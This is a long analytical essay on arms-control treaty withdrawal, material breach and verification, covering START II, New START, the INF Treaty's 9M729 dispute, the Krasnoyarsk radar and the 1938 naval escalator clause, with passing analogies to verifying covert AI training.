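In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, the event the Soviet Union had named as grounds for leaving START I. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, stayed in START I until it expired in December 2009. Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty on warhead cuts, which confirmed that START I remained in force. The text is in the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002), a set of documents that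 the Bush administration sent to Congress. Either party could leave the Moscow Treaty on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

Putin would have struggled to use the 1991 statement anyway, having said in December 2001 that the American exit did not threaten Russia's security.

### How Russia dropped START II

START II, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, Boris Yeltsin's government argued that Russia could not afford to keep its forces at START I levels, so a treaty that also reduced American forces would preserve parity. Critics in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, objected to giving up the multiple-warhead missiles. These missiles are also a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, which has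 to stop several warheads from each one.

The Duma approved START II in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. Article 2 of the ratification law, which the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000) reproduces, listed the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave the treaty. One was American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The others included an arms build-up by countries outside the treaty, nuclear weapons on the territory of new NATO members, weapons that interfered with Russia's early-warning system, and economic or technical problems that made compliance impossible.

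Under Article 9, Russia would not complete ratification of START II until the United States had ratified several agreements from 1997. Some of these covered which former Soviet states belonged to the ABM Treaty and how to distinguish the defences it restricted from defences against shorter-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* treats Article 9 as the most important of the links, with good reason, because it kept START II from entering into force, while Article 2 could operate only after the treaty was in force.

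The law did not commit Russia to leave if a listed event occurred. Article 3 required the president first to try to remove the threat and to consult both chambers of parliament. Putin was more categorical in public. Russian Life reports that in March 2001 he compared the ABM Treaty to an axle and said that the agreements attached to it would "automatically fall apart" without it.

On 14 June 2002 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that none of the conditions for START II's entry into force existed, because the United States had not ratified the 1997 agreements and had left the ABM Treaty. Russia therefore no longer accepted a signatory's duty to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose before it enters into force. Because Russia did not use START II's withdrawal clause, it never had to argue that its supreme interests were in danger.

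Russia lost little by leaving START II. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had released it from the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the part of START II that its parliament liked least. In December 2001 Dmitry Rogozin, who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee, had said that Russia's hands were now untied and that it would keep heavy missiles with multiple warheads.

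### New START and the 2010 statement

New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Its Article XIV contains the standard withdrawal clause, with three months' notice (the treaty is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026)). The ABM Treaty was no longer in force, so Russia could not tie New START to it and had to define a different ground for withdrawal.

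In a statement on New START, available in official translation (U.S. Defense Department, 2010), Russia declared that the treaty could be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity. It said the extraordinary events that permit withdrawal under Article XIV would therefore include a build-up "such that it would give rise to a threat" to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Russia thus objected to any build-up but claimed a right to withdraw only over one that threatened those forces. It did not say how many interceptors that would take.

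Unlike the 1991 trigger, which was a legal act that everyone could date, the 2010 trigger was a technical condition, and Russia would decide for itself when the United States had reached it. But Russia was in a better position than the Soviet Union had been to meet the clause's requirement that withdrawal rest on events related to the treaty's subject matter. In New START's preamble, both parties recognised the link between offensive and defensive arms and agreed that it would become more important as offensive arms declined. They also agreed that the defences then in place did not undermine either side's offensive forces, so Russia could complain only about what the United States added after April 2010.

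The American reply was milder than in 1991. The United States said that it "takes note" of the Russian statement, that its defences were not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia, and that it would continue to improve and deploy them. It did not deny that a large enough build-up could justify withdrawal.

The State Duma's *New START Russian Ratification Law* (2011) listed grounds for leaving, as the 2000 law had, but this time parliament wrote only that extraordinary events "may" include them. One was a missile defence, built by any state or group of states, that could significantly reduce the effectiveness of Russia's nuclear forces. Article 2 set out a response that did not require Russia to leave, by making the development of new weapons better able to overcome missile defences a condition of carrying out the treaty.

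### Russia's response inside the treaty

The United States increased its ground-based interceptors from 30 in 2010 to 44 in 2017 and opened a missile defence site in Romania in 2016. In November 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev warned that the American system in Europe could create grounds for leaving New START, but Russia did not withdraw.

On 1 March 2018 Putin announced several new weapons and presented them as Russia's answer to the American exit from the ABM Treaty. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile; Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. American ground-based interceptors are designed to hit warheads on predictable paths through space, which neither Avangard nor Poseidon follows.

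The link between Avangard and the American exit from the ABM Treaty was partly rhetorical, since Avangard grew out of Soviet research of the 1980s. But that research began when the Soviet Union feared Reagan's planned missile shield, so missile defence may well have been the original reason for it. New START did not stop Russia from building these weapons, and it had a procedure for discussing new kinds of arms. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019, before deploying it.

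By then Russia had been without the ABM Treaty for 17 years. On the day New START was signed, Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010) had recalled the Soviet statement of 1991 and said that in the end it was the United States that left the ABM Treaty, "not Russia that left START".

### The suspension and expiry of New START

In February 2021 Russia and the United States extended New START for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He justified this by saying that the West wanted "to deal us a strategic defeat" and was meddling with Russian nuclear facilities, according to Interfax's *Russia suspends participation in New START, not withdrawing from it*.

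The Foreign Ministry's longer statement that day did mention missile defence. The ministry recalled the 2010 condition and complained that Washington was openly moving in the opposite direction, according to the copy posted by SeaWaves, a naval news site. It also accused the United States of unilaterally removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) had made the same complaint about missile defence two weeks earlier, in reply to an American accusation that Russia was violating the treaty. That accusation concerned inspections, which both countries had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and which Russia prohibited at its sites in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

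Missile defence was therefore a stated ground, but it probably did not cause the suspension. The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors both when Russia extended the treaty in 2021 and when Russia suspended it. By the time of the suspension, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the West was arming Ukraine. PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, called the suspension groundless and interpreted it as pressure for concessions over Ukraine. Moscow's terms for reversing the suspension also suggest that its concerns were broader than missile defence. In Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*, the Foreign Ministry asks Washington for good-faith efforts towards "general de-escalation", which goes well beyond interceptors.

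Suspension was also a lighter step than withdrawal. A withdrawal notice would have had to state the extraordinary events that justified it and would have ended the limits after three months. New START has no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reports that Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and to continue notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But an American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for parts of 2024.

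In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation he apparently did not respond before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left no binding limits on either country's strategic forces. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, argues that an arms race is already under way, though so far Russia and the United States are improving their weapons rather than building more. It points to China's growing arsenal and the missile defence system Washington has announced.

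### Did the warnings restrain the United States?

There is some evidence that the risk of Russia leaving treaties restrained American missile defence. Russia passed its law ratifying START II while Clinton was seeking Russian consent to a missile defence site in Alaska. If he had broken with the ABM Treaty, he would have lost START II, and he left the decision to his successor. In 2013 the Obama administration cancelled the last stage of its European missile defence, which Russia had objected to most because it was meant to stop long-range missiles. Trump ordered a defence openly aimed at Russian missiles only in January 2025, when Russia had almost no treaties left to leave. It had already suspended New START, which had a year left to run.

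But each of these decisions has another explanation. Clinton had two failed intercept attempts to consider. The Obama administration cancelled the European stage in the same speech in which it announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska, citing North Korea. The clearest test came in 2001, when Bush decided to leave the ABM Treaty even though Russia had written the consequence of a US exit into law.

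More plausibly, the warnings mainly kept open Russia's option to leave. They put Moscow's grounds for leaving on record, reassured a sceptical parliament and left the government free to do nothing. Russia did not leave START I when the event named in 1991 occurred. Under New START, it never said that American defences had reached the threshold set in 2010, although it alone could decide whether they had.

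A defender of the warnings could reply that Russia stayed because American defences remained too small to threaten it, and that its threat to leave had helped to keep them small. But Russia also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to their size. The treaties capped the forces of the United States, a richer rival, and leaving would have removed those caps. In 2001 many American analysts dismissed Russian talk of a build-up as a smokescreen because they thought Russia could not pay for one. Russia could also develop weapons to get past the defences without leaving the treaties.

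These reasons made the threat to leave less credible. The United States signed both START I and New START after hearing Moscow's statements, and neither treaty limited the number of its interceptors.

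## What happens when a rival's new weapon breaks the treaty?

When a rival builds a weapon that a treaty forbids, a state can use the treaty's withdrawal clause, and it can also invoke a material breach under the general law of treaties. The United States did both in 2019, when it left the INF Treaty over a Russian cruise missile. In the 1980s it threatened to declare a material breach over a Soviet radar that violated the ABM Treaty, but it stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually dismantled the radar. Russia's complaints about American interceptors after 2002 were different, because no treaty limited those weapons.

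### Material breach and the withdrawal clause

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main statement of general treaty law, covers material breach. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one lets the other end the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part", according to the text reprinted by AALCO, a legal forum of Asian and African governments. The convention defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Building a banned missile would qualify under a treaty whose purpose is to ban such missiles, but filing a report a week late would not.

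A state that uses the withdrawal clause judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave, whereas a state that alleges a breach has to prove a factual claim about another state's conduct. No court will rule on the claim, so in practice the accuser has to convince its allies and other governments. However, it does not have to show that the violation endangers its supreme interests. It cannot use the breach rule against a state outside the treaty, because that state has no obligations under it.

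Breach also allows a state to suspend a treaty, which a withdrawal clause normally does not. The injured state stops complying, but the treaty still exists, and the state can resume compliance if the offender does. Suspension can also be faster than withdrawal. Article 65 of the convention requires written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, a wait of at least three months. In the earlier breakout example, B discovered A's weapon on 1 March and had to comply until 1 September under the withdrawal clause. By invoking a breach, B could have stopped complying by 1 June, or sooner if it could show urgency.

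If one party breaches a treaty with many parties, the others can end or suspend the treaty if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. This last rule suits disarmament treaties, because a state cannot keep a weapon ban towards one rival and drop it towards another.

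### How Russia tested the 9M729

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections ended in May 2001, and each government then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

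The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let the parties test these on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance the missile had flown in a test. For a new cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft and can turn or stop short, the range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A short test flight therefore could not prove that a cruise missile was legal.

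In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of the Russian missile, the 9M729, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said that Russia had begun secret work on it, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to distances "well over" 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range ground missile. By combining the results, Russia obtained a mobile missile with a banned range.

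The American case depends on the claim that both kinds of test used the same missile. If the long flights tested a naval missile and the short ones a different weapon, Russia broke no rule. Coats said that the 9M729 closely resembled other missiles its design bureau was developing at the time, and that Russia probably expected the parallel tests to hide the violation. The resemblance also made the violation harder to prove. Rose Gottemoeller, the senior State Department official for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew about cruise missile tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

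The American government told Congress about its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether it had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate debated in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks it more likely that the government had seen too few launches to be confident of a violation. Both explanations may be true, but the delay shows how long a country can violate a treaty before there is enough evidence to accuse it. The public accusation came six years after Russia's first tests, and Russia finished the test programme by 2015.

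### Public and secret evidence

The American report of July 2014 concluded that Russia had violated the INF Treaty but did not name the missile or describe the evidence. Outside experts spent the next three years proposing candidates, including a short-range cruise missile and a new ballistic missile that the United States later ruled out. On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, an official on the National Security Council, identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

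Washington had told Russia more in private, including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It presumably said less in public to avoid revealing how it had detected the violation, since knowing that would help Russia hide future missiles. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for information in order to find this out. Even his own account, which The Diplomat (2018) called the most detailed American description of the violation so far, included no flight data or photographs that an outsider could check.

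The allies saw more of the evidence than the public did but took years to endorse the accusation. In January 2014 American officials briefed a NATO committee, and in September the alliance's leaders called on Russia to comply fully and verifiably. In October 2018 the NATO secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". Coats briefed defence and intelligence officials in Brussels the following month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018) reports that on 4 December NATO foreign ministers collectively declared for the first time that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

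The new intelligence may have persuaded the allies, but so may the American decision to leave, which Trump had announced on 20 October. Once the treaty was probably lost, they had less to gain by expressing doubt. Lawfare's *What's Happening with the INF Treaty?* describes their endorsement as part of a compromise, in which the United States presumably agreed to the 60-day delay before suspension. Still, Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said in January 2019 that a missile violating the treaty existed and that Russia should verifiably destroy it. Germany wanted to keep the treaty, so it had little reason to exaggerate the violation.

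Better public evidence appeared in 2025, after Russia had begun firing the missile at Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes images of debris from the village of Lapaiivka, including fragments marked 9M729. The village is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a missile launched from Russia must have exceeded the treaty's limit. A military source said it had flown over 1,200 kilometres. The debris does not prove the missile's range in 2018, because Russia could have extended it after the treaty ended, but it makes the Russian account much harder to believe.

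### Russia's denial and counter-claims

At first Russia denied that the missile existed. After Ford named it, Russia acknowledged it but said its range was legal. In November 2018 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, described it as an upgraded Iskander missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test the previous year. That flight could not prove the range was legal, because a cruise missile can fly with a partly filled fuel tank. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

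Russia also accused the United States of three violations. One concerned the rockets used as targets in American missile defence tests. Some of these rockets had motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States had a strong reply, because the treaty covered only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and the targets had never carried warheads.

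The complaint about armed drones was stronger than it sounds, because the treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which comes close to describing a drone. The Americans replied that a drone is a reusable aircraft, since it releases its weapon and returns to base. That distinction is sensible, but the 1987 definition did not include it. The wording no longer fit the technology, and each side could interpret it in its own favour.

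Russia's strongest complaint was about launchers in Europe. The American missile defence site in Romania used a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States said that the land version lacked the software and hardware to fire them. The United States also had the better legal argument, since the treaty counted a launcher only if it had launched a ground-based missile of banned range. But the Congressional Research Service found some logic in the Russian view and suggested that the United States do more to show how the two versions differed.

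In Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, the American negotiator, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. She was right if the inspection covered only the missile's exterior. A joint examination of its fuel tank and weight might have been more useful, but the Americans could not have learned from it what Russia had flown in earlier tests. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but NATO officials did not attend.

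### How the United States left the INF Treaty

The Obama administration found in 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty, but tried to bring it back into compliance. A House bill that year called Russia's conduct a "material breach", but Congress left the phrase out of the final law. On 4 December 2018 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. He said the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

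On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty, relying on customary international law because it has never ratified the Vienna Convention. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, the standard withdrawal clause. Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

Suspension released the United States from its obligations at once. It still let Russia save the treaty, since the White House promised in its *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) to stop the withdrawal if Russia destroyed the missiles and their launchers. The withdrawal notice made the exit valid even if someone later disputed the breach, because each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk.

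The breach argument also made up for a weakness in the case under the withdrawal clause. In 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate that the missile would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The missile threatened American allies and troops abroad, but it could not reach the American mainland from its bases. On 1 February 2019, Pompeo said that Russia had "jeopardized the United States' security interests", as CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (2019) reports. The treaty refers to "supreme interests", a higher standard. Nobody had to argue about whether the missile met that standard, because the violation was serious enough by itself.

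The deadline probably had little chance of changing anything. In a briefing that December, the State Department (2018) said it was implementing the president's decision of 20 October and that there was no reason to think Russia would comply. But the Americans could reasonably argue that Russia had already had plenty of time, since the White House (2019) counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings.

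### China's missiles

When Trump announced the exit from the INF Treaty, he cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty, so it could build any number of missiles of the banned ranges, and the United States could not invoke a material breach against it. Washington could have argued that China's build-up was an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject matter, as it had argued about third countries' missiles in 2001. Instead, its formal declarations relied on the Russian violation, a ground that was easier to defend and put the blame on Moscow.

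Russia had the same complaint about other countries. According to former US defence secretary Robert Gates, Russia's defence minister told him in 2007 that Moscow wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country joined.

Russia could therefore have withdrawn lawfully, on grounds that Washington would have found hard to dismiss. Coats believed that it stayed in the treaty to keep the United States under the ban while Russia built its own missiles. A state that plans to build banned weapons has a strong reason to avoid the withdrawal clause, since withdrawing would free its rival too.

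China probably mattered more to the American decision than the legal papers suggest. The army first sent Typhon, its new ground-launched missile system, to the Philippines in 2024, and its first foreign deployment of a longer-range hypersonic missile was to Australia. But concern about China is difficult to separate from the Russian violation. If Russia had been obeying the treaty, the United States would have had to leave it to respond to China, which had never signed it, and its European allies would hardly have supported that.

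### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States faced an earlier violation in 1983, when its intelligence agencies discovered a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar broke the ABM Treaty's rule on where such radars could stand and which way they could face. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, including missile fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Americans feared it could help guide a nationwide missile defence.

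Moscow said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with a radar in Greenland. But in an internal note of December 1986, now held by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the Soviet radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. Moscow went on denying the violation for almost three more years.

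At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and ruled out any new strategic arms treaty until it did. The statement said that halting construction would not be enough and warned that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach. It also reserved the right to "appropriate and proportionate responses", which left room for a limited countermeasure as well as withdrawal.

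According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, the Soviet Union first offered to remove the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, similar to what it had sought at Reykjavik. It stopped construction in October 1988 and proposed turning the site into a centre for space research. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly" violated the treaty. Workers began taking it down in 1990.

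The United States was right that the Krasnoyarsk radar breached the ABM Treaty, but probably wrong to suspect that it was part of a national missile defence. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, relied on two former Soviet arms control experts who said that the radar was for early warning. The military needed to cover missile routes from the north-east, and building at a legal site in the Arctic would have been much harder and more expensive. Proving a breach does not show why a state committed it. If the United States had left the treaty in 1988 to counter a Soviet national defence, it would probably have been responding to a defence that did not exist.

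Krepon saw a parallel between the radar and the 9M729, since Moscow relied on a weak cover story in both cases. He guessed that Russian generals wanted to recover missiles that Gorbachev had given away. But the radar was much easier to deal with, because it was about 146 metres long, could not move, and broke the treaty through its location and direction, which satellites could see. The 9M729 broke the treaty through its range, which nobody can see from outside. Secret AI training would be more like the missile, because a data centre's exterior does not show which model is being trained inside.

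Politics also made the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar easier to resolve in the 1980s. Gorbachev had inherited the radar from earlier leaders, he wanted a treaty on strategic arms, and the radar was still unfinished. By contrast, Vladimir Putin had been in power throughout the development of the 9M729, and the missile had been deployed since December 2016. Washington's closest equivalent to withholding a strategic arms treaty was to refuse to extend New START, an extension Moscow wanted. The United States granted it in 2021 while the missile remained in service.

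The United States spent about six years pressing Moscow in both cases, so patience does not explain the different outcomes. In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that public exposure had kept Russia from deploying the 9M729, but Russia deployed it a year later. In 1938 the naval powers acted on suspicion that Japan was building oversized battleships. The United States had much better evidence against Russia in 2018 and still could not make it give up the weapon.

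### Who was freed by the INF exit?

Leaving the INF Treaty released the United States from a ban that Russia was already breaking. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon launched a Tomahawk from the ground in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon could test so soon because the Tomahawk was an existing naval missile and because research within the treaty's limits had begun in December 2017. The missile was fired from an Mk-41 launcher on a trailer. The test showed that Russia's worry about the launcher's design was not absurd, though it did not show that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks.

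Fielding the new weapons took longer. Typhon arrived in the Philippines almost five years after the treaty ended. Russia already had four battalions of the 9M729 in 2019, according to American briefings to allies. After the withdrawal, Russia could build more of them without pretending their range was short.

As a substitute for the treaty, Putin promised in 2019 not to deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). NATO rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and of the American missile defence sites in Poland and Romania. The United States showed some interest in new limits in early 2022 but withdrew from the talks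 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing Typhon's deployments in the Philippines and Australia and an American missile that had flown beyond its original limit of 499 kilometres in a 2021 test. This was a poor account of who had moved first, because Russia had fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine in November 2024, and the West had long accused it of breaking the moratorium with the 9M729. In September 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Russia was also preparing final tests of a ballistic missile with a range of up to 800 kilometres (Kyiv Independent, *Russia plans final test of new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*, 2026).

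## What did the naval powers do in 1938 when they suspected Japan of building oversized battleships?

In 1938 Britain and the United States believed that Japan was secretly building battleships larger than their naval treaty with France allowed. Japan had not signed the treaty, so they could not accuse it of a breach. Rather than withdraw, they used the treaty's escalator clause, which let them exceed a limit for stated reasons while the treaty stayed in force. On 30 June the three governments raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. American officials admitted in private that they lacked convincing evidence, but the suspicion was correct.

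### A treaty without Japan

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships and each navy's total tonnage, and provided for a later conference on technical developments. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936, and in January 1936 it walked out of the London conference on a successor treaty.

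Britain, France and the United States signed the successor treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps), on 25 March 1936. Article 4 limited a battleship to 35,000 tons standard displacement, which is roughly its weight when fully manned and armed but without fuel. A heavier ship can carry bigger guns, thicker armour and stronger engines, so designers who kept to the limit had to trade these off against each other.

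The new treaty required each party to tell the others its building programme every year, and then to give them each ship's dimensions, guns and speed at least four months before laying the keel. It did not limit how many battleships a party could build. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942.

Article 4 also set a maximum gun calibre of 14 inches, which would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington Treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to prove anything. But this came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. The British therefore reused their 14-inch design, while the Americans, on a different schedule, could still give their new ships 16-inch guns.

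Before the deadline, the British government planned to ask Japan not to force other powers to use the treaty's escalator clause and "so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

### How Article 25 worked

The dispute of 1938 concerned a different escalator, Article 25, which dealt with ships built by countries outside the treaty. It worked in five steps:

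1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the treaty's limits on size or guns.
2. A party that thinks its security requires a response notifies the others, "stating precisely the nature and extent of the proposed departures" and its reasons.
3. The parties consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
4. Three months after the first notification, every party may exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.
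5. A party that builds a larger ship must still send the others its particulars before laying the keel, but it no longer has to wait four months.

Under Article 25 each party judged for itself whether its security required a response, much as a state does under the withdrawal clause. But a government that invoked the article needed grounds for saying that an oversized ship existed or that another country had authorised one. The article begins "In the event of any vessel", whereas the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause depends on what a party "decides".

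Article 26 was easier to satisfy. A party could invoke it over "any change of circumstances" that, in its own opinion, materially affected its security. This allowed it only to change its building programme for the current year, for instance by adding a ship. It could not exceed the limits on size, which required a fact rather than a government's opinion.

Once one party had invoked Article 25, even parties with no complaint could exceed the treaty's limits, and they could do so for aircraft carriers and submarines as well as battleships. A Japanese battleship in the Pacific could have given France the right to build an oversized submarine for the Mediterranean, subject to little except consultation.

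### The notes of 5 February

Britain, France and the United States delivered notes in Tokyo on 5 February 1938. ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II* quotes the main sentence. The three governments cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or intended to build ships above the limits. They wrote that unless Japan explicitly assured them the reports were wrong, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic".

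*Strong Cruisers*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, carries a New York Times correspondent's report that Washington was convinced Japan was building or planning one or two 43,000-ton battleships, largely for show. American naval experts worried more about the large cruisers they thought Japan was building.

Japan refused on 12 February. In its reply, summarised in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan objected that the notes implied it was violating a treaty it had not signed. It argued that exchanging information would not produce disarmament unless governments also limited the number of ships. It also saw no logic in assuming that a country was building oversized ships merely because it would not describe them. According to Hansard (1938), the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons two days later that Japan had also turned down an offer to consult on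 future limits for tonnage and guns.

The Japanese argument about numbers had some force, because a treaty that limits only the size of ships benefits the country that can afford the most ships, and Japan was much poorer than the United States. Its navy also had an ordinary reason for secrecy. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that naval circles there called secrecy indispensable to a country with the weaker fleet.

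A refusal to answer is evidence that a country is hiding a ship only if a country with nothing to hide would have been more likely to answer. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Japan is or is not building oversized ships. He expects Japan to refuse 95% of the time if it is building them and, because it objects to the question on principle, 80% of the time if it is not. After a refusal, he should raise the probability that Japan is building them only from 50% to 54%. If he expects Japan to refuse only 20% of the time when it is not building them, the same refusal should raise the probability to 83%.

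The lower figure was probably closer to the truth. Even before the April 1937 deadline on guns, when Japan had not yet laid down the new ships, Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, doubted that Japanese naval officials would reveal their building plans. In February 1938 a Japanese Admiralty official told the press that even assuring others that Japan had no battleships above 35,000 tons would be a step back towards the old ratios. Japan's refusal therefore added little evidence beyond the reports. The same problem would arise if a state refused to answer questions about a suspected covert training run.

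An assurance from Japan would not have settled the matter either. Germany had accepted the same limits in an agreement with Britain, but it declared its battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons while building a ship of nearly 42,000.

Japan, or at least its ambassador in London, considered giving assurances. Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 1 March that the ambassador had asked the Foreign Office what would make escalation unnecessary. The British wanted Japan to state that it had not built any ship outside the limits, was not building one and had no present intention of doing so. They also wanted maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and due warning if Japan changed its mind, but they did not ask for inspections. Japan would receive similar information in return, and nobody would have to publish the figures.

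Foreign Office officials were not hopeful and thought it would probably be better to begin escalation at once and use the three-month wait to talk. Japan gave no assurances. The Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan decided in April not to answer the notes invoking the clause.

### Choosing an article without proof

*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes a disagreement within the American government over how to respond. The navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, wanted to act with Britain and only for the types that the United States meant to build. He preferred Article 26 because he thought Washington could not certify that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship.

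Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, shared Davis's doubt. On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, told the London embassy that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. But he believed that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. A marginal note reading "OK F.D.R." shows that President Franklin Roosevelt approved the telegram.

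At the meeting on 1 March, the French representative, Roger Cambon, said that France had also been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. He asked the British and Americans to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect countries that still observed it, among which he counted Germany and the Soviet Union.

Hull's reasoning fitted Article 26 better than Article 25. A country's refusal to answer questions could plausibly count as a change of circumstances under Article 26, but Article 25 required evidence of a ship. Article 26 would have been of little use to him, however, because he wanted larger ships with no upper limit on their size, and only Article 25 offered that.

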